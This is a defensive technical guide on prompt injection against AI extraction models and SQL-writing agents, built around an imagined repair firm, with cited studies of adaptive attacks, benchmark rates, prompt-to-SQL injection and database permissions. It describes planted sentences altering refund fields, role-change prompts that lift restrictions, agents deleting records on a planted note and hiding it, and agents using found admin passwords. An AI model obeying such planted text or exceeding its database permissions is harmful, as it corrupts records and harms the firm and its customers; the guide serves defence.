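The firm describes `refund_request` as the money the caller wants back. The model returns something like the first value below if it follows that description, and something like the second if it follows the planted sentence.

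```
"refund_request": "Wants $80 back for a duplicate dishwasher charge"
"refund_request": "$80 for duplicate dishwasher charge, approved by billing"
```

Both values are valid strings, so the handler stores either one. The second presents the caller's words as a fact the firm has established, and neither the staff nor the nightly agent can tell from the field where the approval came from. The same sentence might also change the summary, which could mention the approval or omit the agent's promise to look into the charge.

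### What a schema guarantees

One obvious improvement is to replace the free-text field with stricter ones. A JSON schema is a description of the form that a piece of JSON must take. The repair firm might try this one:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "refund_amount":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
    "refund_reason":   {"enum": ["double_charge", "faulty_repair",
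                                 "missed_visit", "none"]},
    "refund_approved": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["refund_amount", "refund_reason", "refund_approved"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Software can enforce a schema while the model is writing by removing, at each step, the tokens that would break it. Or a program can check the finished answer and reject it if it doesn't fit. With full enforcement, the amount can't be "eighty" or 9,000, the reason must be one of the four listed, and the model can't add a fourth field or an explanation.

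None of this ensures that the values are correct. The planted sentence can still change `refund_approved` from false to true, because the schema allows both. The firm also cannot assume that a model will always follow the schema. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) used a fixed schema to collect scores from models that were all supposed to support one, but some of the weaker models often failed to follow it. The firm's handler should therefore check every value again before storing it.

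The schema shouldn't include the `refund_approved` field. A phone call with a customer can't establish whether the firm has approved a refund, and the billing system already has that information. Removing the field protects the firm better than trying to make the model fill it in correctly.

An attacker can send at most log₂ *n* bits per call through each remaining field, where *n* is the number of values the field can take. The table ranks some common field types by this limit, from lowest to highest.

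| Field | Possible values | Maximum bits | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Reverse one decision |
| One of four reasons | 4 | 2 | Send the case to a different member of staff |
| Whole dollars from 0 to 500 | 501 | About 9 | Choose any amount up to the limit |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | About 27 | Direct a refund to any account |
| Email address or web link | Depends on the length allowed | Often several hundred | Supply a destination for messages or data, or hide a short text inside the link |
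| Free text of up to 500 characters | Practically unlimited | Over 3,000 | Write instructions for the next model or a convincing story for the staff |

A yes-or-no field that releases a payment is more dangerous than a comment nobody reads, even though the comment can hold more text. But only the last two types have room for an instruction to another model, such as the nightly agent or a model that writes database queries. If the repair firm replaces `refund_request` with an amount and a reason, that column can no longer carry instructions, although `transcript` and `summary` still can.

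ElevenLabs' payload includes a written rationale with every extracted value, so even a yes-or-no answer comes with free text that the model wrote after reading the caller's words. A handler that stores the whole result object will store this text too, and the firm may not notice. The firm should store only the value, or keep the rationale where the nightly agent doesn't read it.

### Experiments on summaries and fixed answers

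Security teams increasingly use models to read computer logs, which often include text supplied by attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested the effect of instructions planted in that text and found that summaries were much easier to manipulate than classifications. A model summarising a log has to decide what matters enough to include and how to describe anything uncertain, so planted text has more ways to influence the result than when the model only has to choose a label.

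The most effective attack on summaries imitated the end of the log, then added a false verdict that the activity was harmless. It succeeded 96% of the time against simple defences. The summaries almost never repeated the false verdict. Instead, they left out the attack recorded in the log, described it in milder terms or stated that no action was needed. A monitoring program that searched for the label "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these summaries. At the repair firm, a filter that looks for the word "approved" would likewise miss a summary that leaves out the agent's remark that the caller had already received a refund.

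Restricting the model's output reduced this attack's success rate to 38%. The model could no longer write freely, but it could still pick a template that suited the attacker. This is probably the closest available measurement of how much a strict schema helps, and it suggests that a schema can prevent many failures but still leave a substantial number. Telephone transcripts might give different results, because a caller can't easily pronounce the symbols that mark the end of a log, though a typed caller name or a message from a web page could include them.

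*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) ran 100 injections from real web pages through several models and checked each response by hand. It counted an injection as successful if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page. This test suits complete takeovers, but it could miss an ordinary-looking summary that leaves out one important fact.

Limiting a field to a fixed set of answers does not make it safe either. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) hid instructions in multiple-choice questions telling the model to skip the question and give a particular option, and this fooled models even on very simple questions. The wrong answer was still one of the permitted letters, just as `double_charge` is a permitted reason even when the firm charged no one twice.

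### Defences at the model

The vendor can try to make the extraction model less likely to obey instructions in the transcript. The simplest method is to put the untrusted text between tags and tell the model that everything inside is data. David C notes that Microsoft found marking techniques helpful and that even simple XML tags can make an attack harder. But an attacker who can guess the closing tag can include it in their text, much like the false end of the log in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. A long random tag that changes with every request prevents this, although the model may still follow an instruction that stays inside the tags.

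A second approach, often called an instruction hierarchy, is to **train the model to rank instructions** from the developer above those from the user, and both above anything in a document or tool result. This depends on the transcript being in a low-priority part of the prompt. If the vendor's software pastes the transcript into the same message as the field descriptions, the training does little to help the model rank one above the other. The repair firm can't see how the vendor builds this prompt, but it can ask the vendor.

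**Detectors** are separate models, usually small, that classify text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it. A simpler version blocks known phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Detection is particularly difficult on a refund line because honest callers often say that somebody at the firm has already approved their refund, and a planted sentence may differ only slightly from theirs.

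#### Attacks adapted to each defence

Developers often test such defences against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that these tests are a poor measure of how a defence performs against an attacker who knows it and keeps trying. They tested 12 published defences, ten mainly for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks. All their attacks involved repeatedly writing a candidate text, trying it, scoring the result and using the score to write a better one. Some attacks were automated, using reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model suggested changes. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

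The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded against the ten injection defences. The tests differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Successful adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the trusted request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
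| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the method |

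Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks that came with the benchmark, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in the competition together succeeded in every scenario.

The attack on Data Sentinel is the most relevant to extraction. Before the main model sees a text, Data Sentinel gives the text to a detector model with a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the defence treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues targeted a model that was meant to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They planted a passage that made it sort texts into spam and normal messages instead, presenting the new task as if it were part of the old one. The detector didn't flag the passage,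 and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as with no defence. In the repair firm's case, a caller could try to redefine what counts as a "requested" refund without ever telling the model to ignore its instructions.

Unlike a caller, these attackers had plenty of computing power and usually saw the result of each attempt. The detectors also gave them a confidence score. A caller to the repair firm doesn't see the extracted fields and learns only whether a refund arrives. But anyone can open an account with the same vendor, define a field called `refund_request`, practise on it for as long as they like and then ring the firm with a sentence that works. They still wouldn't know the firm's exact wording, though it's probably not hard to guess.

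Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. But the researchers' own attacks got past several detectors combined, so adding more didn't solve the problem.

### Defences trained against adaptive attackers

Published replies from the designers of the 12 defences are hard to find. Later work has mostly responded to the criticism by using attackers that adapt during training. Nasr and colleagues had noted that, in image recognition, only this kind of training gave meaningful protection.

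OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily give it a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each set of attacks and tested it with three kinds of attack that weren't used in the retraining.

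Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. In the worst test for the larger collection, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller one. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. Their explanation for the weaker defence is that an automated attacker tends to find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and then reword it thousands of times.

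Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the model to check before each action whether it serves what the user asked for. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for AI agents, off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text around 250 times succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. These results are much better than those of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, although the tests are not directly comparable. PIPETTE may help less with extraction, because the firm did ask the model to fill in `refund_request`, and the attack changes only the value.

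In one test from the same experiment, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but only by discarding every document it flagged. The agent then completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks under attack. If the repair firm's vendor discarded every suspicious transcript, some customers' complaints would be lost. The vendor would do better to keep each suspicious transcript, leave its extracted fields empty and ask a member of staff to read it.

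### How resistant are current models?

The newest models resist injection far better than those of a few years ago, but the figures depend heavily on the test. The table below gives results for indirect injection, where the planted text is in material the model reads during a task. The figures from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

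| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, as reported by Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's public tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |
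| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron, and adds that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The figure for Moonshot's Kimi comes from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which a vendor can download and run on its own machines. A vendor that does this to save money could give the repair firm much weaker protection than one that uses a leading closed model, and the firm would see no difference in the webhook.

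Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them, and it gets many of the attacks from public competitions. In the latest competition, held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make 26 models misbehave in various ways, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models treat as real instructions. A caller would struggle to say such a passage aloud but could type it into a field.

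OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate for GPT-6 Sol on indirect injection comes from the robustness score of 97.13% reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The same model scored 99.99% against direct attacks, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap between the two kinds of attack, failing on about 0.05% of direct ones. Planted text in a transcript could count as either kind, depending on how the vendor passes the transcript to the model. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in practice.

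The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Opus 5 controlled a web browser, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. The second safeguard doesn't help when a model writes a false value in a field, because that involves no dangerous action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

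Extraction is repetitive, so vendors have good reason to use a small, cheap model such as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which is designed for that kind of work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It did worse than Anthropic's larger models on Gray Swan's benchmark, but mostly when it operated a graphical interface, which matters little for reading transcripts.

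A low success rate for single attempts can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly, and the rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. At the repair firm, a caller who fails 20 times may keep failing, but one who finds a sentence that works can probably use it again.

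None of these tests measured how often a caller can change a field extracted from a telephone transcript. They mostly involved agents that browse, write code or use tools, and an attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful action. A small change to a summary is easier to cause and harder to notice, as the experiment with security logs showed, so the low attack success rates for leading models may understate the risk for this use. The repair firm can get a better estimate by planting sentences in a few hundred old transcripts, running the vendor's extraction on them and comparing the fields with those from the original transcripts.

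### Injected fields and ordinary lies

A caller who lies doesn't need any of these techniques. If someone falsely says that the firm charged them twice, a perfect extraction model will record that they want a refund for a double charge. The field accurately records the call, even though the claim is false. An injection makes the field itself wrong, because a careful person reading the same transcript would have filled it in differently.

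Better models, instruction ranking, detectors and comparisons between the field and the transcript can help only with injections. A staff member who reads in the field that billing approved the refund, and then finds in the transcript that only the caller said so, will spot the problem. A second model could make the same comparison more cheaply, but it would also have to read the planted sentence and might follow it too.

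A program can catch both by comparing the claim with something the caller can't influence. For a double charge, it can look in the billing system for two payments for the same repair. If it finds only one, it should refuse the refund, however the claim got into the table. If it finds two, it should take the amount from the billing record, so a caller who is owed $80 can't use a planted sentence to get $500. It should likewise take approval from the firm's own approval records. David C generally recommends relying on fixed rules outside the model, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from it.

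The billing record can confirm that a neighbour's account was charged twice, but not that the caller has any right to the money. Caller ID can't prove this either, because callers can falsify it. The firm can ring back on the number it already holds for the account, or return the money only to the card that made the payment. Ringing back also helps when the caller was honest and the planted text came from a third party's material, such as the supplier's catalogue, because the customer can say they never asked for a refund.

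Some claims can't be checked against records in another system. If a caller says the technician scratched the kitchen floor, somebody has to ask the technician or look at a photograph. Summaries have a similar problem, because no other system holds the correct version. Anyone who decides a disputed refund at the repair firm should therefore see the transcript next to the summary, and be able to play the recording if the two differ.

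## How model output reaches the database

After extraction, the repair firm has a transcript, a summary, an account number and a refund request, and a program writes them to the `calls` table. The risk at this step depends on how much of the database command the model decides. In a **fixed query**, a programmer writes the command in advance and the model supplies only values, such as the text of a summary. In a query with a **chosen target**, the model also picks the table, column or record the command applies to. In a **model-written query**, the model writes the command itself.

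The firm's webhook handler needs only fixed queries. A phone agent's tools may let the model choose targets, and a dashboard assistant that answers staff questions may write its own SQL.

### Fixed queries

A careless handler in Python might build its command like this:

```
query = "INSERT INTO calls (transcript) VALUES ('" + transcript + "')"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If the caller says "I don't owe this", the database receives:

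```
INSERT INTO calls (transcript) VALUES ('I don't owe this')
```

The apostrophe ends the value after `'I don'`, so the database rejects the command and the firm loses the record of an honest call.

The parameterised version puts a placeholder, `%s`, where the value belongs and passes the transcript separately:

```
query = "INSERT INTO calls (transcript) VALUES (%s)"
cursor.execute(query, (transcript,))
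```

The database parses the command before it receives the transcript, so the transcript can't change what the command does. The database then stores an apostrophe in the transcript like any other character. Some database libraries instead put the value into the command themselves, after marking each apostrophe as ordinary text. The result is the same if the library does this correctly. The developer can still undo the protection by writing `query % transcript`, which pastes the transcript into the command as a Python string and looks very similar to the safe version.

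A parameter can't change the structure of a command, but characters in it can still have a special meaning within that command. If a tool looks up accounts with `LIKE`, the SQL operator for matching patterns, the value `%` matches every account because `LIKE` treats that character as "any text". For account numbers, the programmer should use `=` instead.

#### Second-order SQL injection

A parameterised query saves text exactly as it arrived, including anything an attacker put in it. In second-order SQL injection, one program stores such text safely, and another program later pastes it into a different query. Suppose somebody at the repair firm writes a weekly report that counts how often each refund request occurs:

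```
query = ("SELECT count(*) FROM calls WHERE refund_request = '"
         + row["refund_request"] + "'")
```

The report works until it reaches a row with the value "Wants $80 back because the pump didn't work". The apostrophe ends the text early, as it did in the careless handler, and a deliberately crafted value could change what the query does.

Programmers who would never paste text from a web form into a query may still trust a value from their own database. Testers can miss the fault because the handler accepts the text without an error and the failure comes days later in another program. That program may use a database account with wider permissions than the handler's.

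Escaping the text before storage doesn't help, because the database removes the escape marks as it saves the value, and the next program to read it gets the original apostrophe. Extraction can make the attack easier, because the model that fills in `refund_request` may turn the spoken word "quote" into the symbol.

The firm therefore has to use parameters in every query, even when the values come from its own tables. The same applies to stored procedures, which are programs that run inside the database and sometimes build commands by joining text.

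### When the model chooses the target

Suppose the phone agent has a tool for correcting contact details. The model supplies a column name and a new value, and the program updates the caller's account. A parameter can carry the new value but not the column name, because the database must know which columns a command uses before it can check permissions and plan the work. In PostgreSQL, a placeholder for the column name after `SET` causes an error. The command `SELECT %s FROM accounts` runs, but with the value `email` it returns the word "email" once for every account instead of the email addresses.

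A developer who runs into this may paste the model's choice into the command. An allowlist, a fixed list of permitted choices, is safer:

```
COLUMNS = {"phone": "phone_number", "address": "postal_address"}
column = COLUMNS[choice]      # any other choice raises an error
query = "UPDATE accounts SET " + column + " = %s WHERE account_number = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (new_value, account_number))
```

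This code still joins pieces of text, but the programmer wrote every piece, and the model's output only selects an entry from the list. Many libraries can also quote a column name so that strange characters in it can't alter the command, but quoting alone would still let the model pick a real column that callers shouldn't access, such as `credit_balance`.

The account number is harder to protect. Passing it as a parameter keeps it from being run as SQL, but the number still determines whose details the program changes. If a caller gives a neighbour's number, the database receives a valid command to update the neighbour's account. An allowlist of existing accounts wouldn't help, because the neighbour's account would be on it.

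Web developers call this weakness an insecure direct object reference, meaning that a program accepts an identifier without checking whether the requester may use it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, include it in a survey of older web attacks that can now pass through a language model. They argue that the weakness is usually already present in code that trusts its input, and that the model gives an attacker a way to influence that code. Their experiment tested a different attack, in which a model makes a server send requests, so it gives no success rate for this one.

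The program should take the account number from a step it controls, such as a login or a code sent to the phone number on file. The model can still choose between `phone` and `address`, but it can't choose the account. If the caller hasn't completed that step, the tool should reject the change.

### When the model writes the query

The repair firm's manager may want to ask the dashboard how many callers requested refunds last week, without learning SQL. A developer can build an assistant for this in a few lines of code with LangChain or LlamaIndex, two open-source frameworks. The framework puts the question and a description of the tables into a prompt, and the model writes a query. The framework runs the query on the database, adds the results to the prompt and asks the model for an answer in plain English.

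LangChain can do this with a chain, which runs one query per question, or an agent, which can run several and decides on each after seeing the previous result.

Both forms are open to prompt-to-SQL injection, in which an attacker gets the model to write a harmful query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues made the first detailed study of it in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2025). They built a small job board with a chatbot. One table held users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another held job postings, which any user could write. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any command. The attacker could use the chat and the site's forms but didn't know the code or the table names at first. The chatbot would reveal the table names if asked.

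Pedro and colleagues ran each of seven attacks 20 times. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, set to keep its answers as consistent as possible.

| Attack | What the attacker did | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Typed the SQL command into the chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | Asked for the change in plain English | 100% | 100% |
| Copy a table | Asked for everything in the users table | 100% | 100% |
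| Get around a ban on changes | Told the model to act as an assistant without restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Get around a limit on reading | Claimed to be a different user | 100% | 100% |
| Manipulate an answer | Wrote in a job posting that there were no jobs | 100% | 60% |
| Run several queries | Planted instructions in the database to change another user's email address | Not applicable | 100% |

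In the first three attacks, the developers had added no restrictions to LangChain's standard prompt, so the model did what the user asked. The next two attacks tested restrictions written into the prompt. One told the model never to change the database. A plain request to ignore that instruction failed, but giving the model a new role worked. The other limited answers to the current user's data and supplied that user's ID, but when an attacker claimed to be user 2, the model accepted the claim.

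The last two attacks are closest to the repair firm's situation, because the attacker never has to use the chatbot and only plants text in the database, then waits for an honest user to ask a question. When the agent did not repeat the false claim that there were no jobs, it either left the attacker's posting out of its answer or listed it with the others. In the attack with several queries, the agent replaced the victim's email address with the attacker's, then ran a normal query and answered the original question. The attacker could then have used password recovery to take over the account. At the repair firm, the planted text would be in a transcript instead of a job posting, and a manager's question about last week's refunds would trigger the attack.

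Pedro and colleagues then tried seven models. Two of them, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to work as agents. The four attacks on restricted prompts worked on the other five, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna. However, after changing the victim's email address, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating it. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required more elaborate text.

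#### Five real applications

To see whether real software had the same weaknesses, Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications on their own machines. They hired two security analysts, who practised on the job board and then had up to three hours for each application. Across the applications and the two OpenAI models, the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations in which an attack could apply.

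The code of two applications prevented some attacks without relying on the model to notice them. Dataherald rejected every query that would change data, so only answer manipulation worked. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the attack that needs several.

The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to write attacks. They gave it 361 example prompts, of which 75 had worked on the job board, and let it make up to 40 attempts at each combination. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations: 9 of the 11 that used GPT-3.5, but only 2 of the 12 that used GPT-4.

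The applications came from a search of public code on GitHub, and some had few users, so the results can't show how common the weakness is in commercial products. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article for practitioners, describes public reports of anyone destroying a company's database this way as rare. But it lists three numbered vulnerabilities in frameworks that run model-written queries, and mentions cases in which attackers got around tools that were supposed to be read-only.

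#### Do newer models resist?

Those tests used models from 2023, and the later article repeats the results without testing newer models. It treats GPT-4's greater resistance as incidental because a determined attacker still succeeded.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested more recent models in *Data Agents Under Attack* (June 2026), a study of AI agents that analyse company databases. One of their 14 attacks planted SQL in table cells and column comments, where an agent would find it during ordinary work and might include it in its next query. They ran 25 versions of this attack on each system. Four of the results are for DB-GPT, an open-source agent, run with a different model each time.

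| System | Successful attacks with planted SQL |
|---|---|
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 24% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from the job board, because Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one limited to a single reply. They also fixed the attack texts in advance instead of adapting them to each target, so a persistent attacker might do better. With only 25 attempts, a system that fails one time in ten could still score zero by luck. But the Databricks result probably isn't entirely luck, because the system also blocked most of the other hijacking attempts, often citing a policy it had to follow.

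Small models, which firms can run cheaply on their own machines, have the same problem. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, asked agents to summarise the five newest support notes in an invented shop's database. One note told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order first and not to mention it. The four main models had 8 to 12 billion parameters. When they read the note, they followed it in 35% of trials on ClickHouse, 38% on MySQL, 43% on PostgreSQL and 48% on SQLite. The repair firm's staff would also ask only for a summary.

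Comparable database tests of the newest models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, are hard to find. Their low failure rates on general injection tests suggest they would do better, but that isn't enough reason for the firm to let them write queries with full permissions.

### Why parameters don't protect model-written queries

In a fixed query, the programmer decides what the command does before the caller supplies any values. An attacker can change the command only if the database parses part of a value as SQL, and parameters prevent that. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues that a remedy based on syntax is enough because a well-defined parser reads SQL.

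When the model writes the query, an attacker's planted text can cause it to write a complete, valid command to delete the cancelled orders. The database runs this command as it would any other, without misreading anything. Conventional SQL injection detectors look for values that have escaped from a template, but Pedro and colleagues note that there may be no template here. Even if the model puts every value in a parameter, its query could still delete the wrong rows.

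*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, lists parameterised queries among the countermeasures to SQL injection. In these systems, parameterised queries help only where a programmer has fixed everything in the command except the values. Pedro and colleagues' first recommendation is to use parameterised queries or programming interfaces instead of letting the model write SQL.

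The repair firm can follow that advice for its nightly agent, which needs the same information every night, by having a programmer write one query that fetches the day's new rows. The manager's questions are harder to predict, and *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers can't foresee every query that future tasks will need. The firm could offer fixed queries for the 20 most common questions and allow model-written queries only for staff, with the defences below.

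### Defences around the query

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangShield, a set of extensions for LangChain. In tests, the four together stopped all seven attacks. The table shows which attacks each defence stopped and the average delay it added.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Deleting a table, changing records, getting around a ban on changes, running several queries | 0.7 milliseconds |
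| Query rewriting | Copying a table, getting around a limit on reading | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading data | Copying a table, getting around a limit on reading | Not measured; longer prompts cost more and take longer |
| Guard model | Manipulating an answer, running several queries | 0.43 seconds, as reported |

**Query checking** examines the model's SQL before the database runs it. Here it allowed only `SELECT`, the command for reading data. The check is fast and doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it permits any read, so it can't protect private data.

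A check that blocks a list of forbidden commands fails when its writers forget one or an attacker disguises it. *AgentNLQ* (2026), another system that turns questions into SQL, uses such a list to block nine kinds of statement, including insert, delete and drop. Kaya and colleagues tested a similar list against scripted mistakes. It blocked all six mass updates but only half of the 12 mass deletions, and it missed every command they had written to get around it. Even the six blocked updates are weak evidence, because the same people wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week.

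A list of permitted commands is better, but the checker must parse the whole query. In PostgreSQL, a query that ends in a `SELECT` can contain a deletion in an earlier clause, and a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data.

**Query rewriting** limits a query to the rows that the current user may see. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, LangShield changes the first query below into the second:

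```
SELECT email FROM users
SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
```

The program takes user ID 5 from the user's login, so the user no longer gains anything by claiming to be user 2. The developer has to list every sensitive table and its condition in a configuration file, and any table missing from the file remains unprotected.

**Preloading** fetches the user's own data with a fixed query and puts it into the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. It suits small amounts of data, such as one customer's last five repairs. In LangShield, the model can still write a query if it finds the preloaded data insufficient. Preloading therefore prevents the model from querying the database only if the program also removes the model's access to it.

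#### The guard model

The other three defences can't stop answer manipulation, because the harmful text is in data that the assistant is allowed to read. LangShield's guard, a second model without database access, checks the query results before they reach the main model. If it flags a possible attack, the program stops.

Pedro and colleagues tested three versions of a guard model on 60 attack texts from the analysts. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, the version given only the query results caught 55%. Adding the user's question raised this to 88%, and also prompting the guard to write out its reasoning first raised it to 100%. With GPT-4, the same three versions caught 98%, 95% and 93%, so the additions helped only the weaker model.

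They then put a small, fast detector in front of the guard, which cut the total time for the 60 texts from 147 seconds to 64. The paper gives an average of 0.43 seconds per check, but 64 seconds for 60 texts is just over one second each. Either delay is tolerable in a chat. In a larger test, the detector and guard together caught 99.55% of 1,120 attack texts, missing about five. With or without the detector, the guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results.

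These results probably overstate how well a guard would work at the repair firm. A model produced many of the 1,120 texts by rewriting the analysts' attacks, and nobody wrote them to fool the guard. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to other detectors, most of those detectors failed at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 also wrote the 150 harmless results, which may be easier to recognise than a real caller's claim that somebody has already approved a refund.

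### Permissions inside the database

LangShield works in the program that sends queries, and a mistake there can let a harmful query through. The database can enforce its own limits on every query, regardless of its source. Pedro and colleagues recommend such limits but didn't test them, because their defences had to fit inside LangChain.

A **role** is a database account with a list of permissions. The firm could create one for the dashboard assistant that can read two columns of `calls` and do nothing else:

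```
CREATE ROLE dashboard_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (summary, refund_request) ON calls TO dashboard_reader;
```

If the model then writes a query that deletes rows or reads phone numbers, PostgreSQL rejects it, provided nobody has granted broader permissions elsewhere. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that switches the database connection to read-only mode, and calls it strictly more reliable than instructions in a prompt. A role gives stronger protection because it can't grant itself permissions it lacks, whereas model-written SQL may be able to switch off read-only mode if the program accepts several commands at once.

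Models do not reliably follow instructions in a prompt, even when nobody is attacking. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary questions along with a list of what each user could access. On BIRD, a set of questions about realistic databases, GPT-5 broke the rules in 10.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7.7%. In some of these cases, the model should have refused to answer but wrote a query using only permitted columns.

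Hiding the forbidden columns from the models didn't reliably reduce violations. The violation rate fell for several models but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5 mini, which tried to read real forbidden columns about twice as often as before, apparently by guessing their names. Fei and colleagues argue that the database itself should enforce access rules.

#### Roles that allow too much

A restricted database role helps only if it forbids the command that does the damage. Kaya and colleagues compared each database's standard account with a restricted role based on its vendor's advice. On PostgreSQL, the restricted role couldn't delete or empty whole tables but could still delete rows. Agents permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials with each. About half of the losses with the standard account came from the planted note about cancelled orders, and the restricted role allowed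 those deletions too. In some trials where the database refused to empty a table, the agent deleted its rows instead.

On Valkey, a database that stores values under keys, most losses came from commands that wipe a whole database. The restricted role blocked those commands, and losses fell from 48 of 432 trials to none. The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work that the models could do without them, and success on simple tasks fell by at most nine percentage points.

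A read-only role would have stopped the deletions on PostgreSQL, and the repair firm's dashboard assistant needs only read access. The webhook handler needs permission to add rows to `calls` but not to delete them. Giving each program its own role also limits second-order injection, since a program that runs the weekly report with a read-only role can't change an account even if somebody plants SQL in a refund request.

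The firm must also keep passwords out of any table the role can read. Kaya and colleagues stored an administrator's login in one of the shop's tables. Restricted agents found it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make changes their own role didn't allow.

#### Row-level security

A role usually covers whole tables or columns, but some users should see only certain rows. With **row-level security**, the database adds a condition to every query on a table, much as LangShield's rewriting does. If the repair firm let customers ask an assistant about their own calls, it might use this rule in PostgreSQL:

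```
ALTER TABLE calls ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
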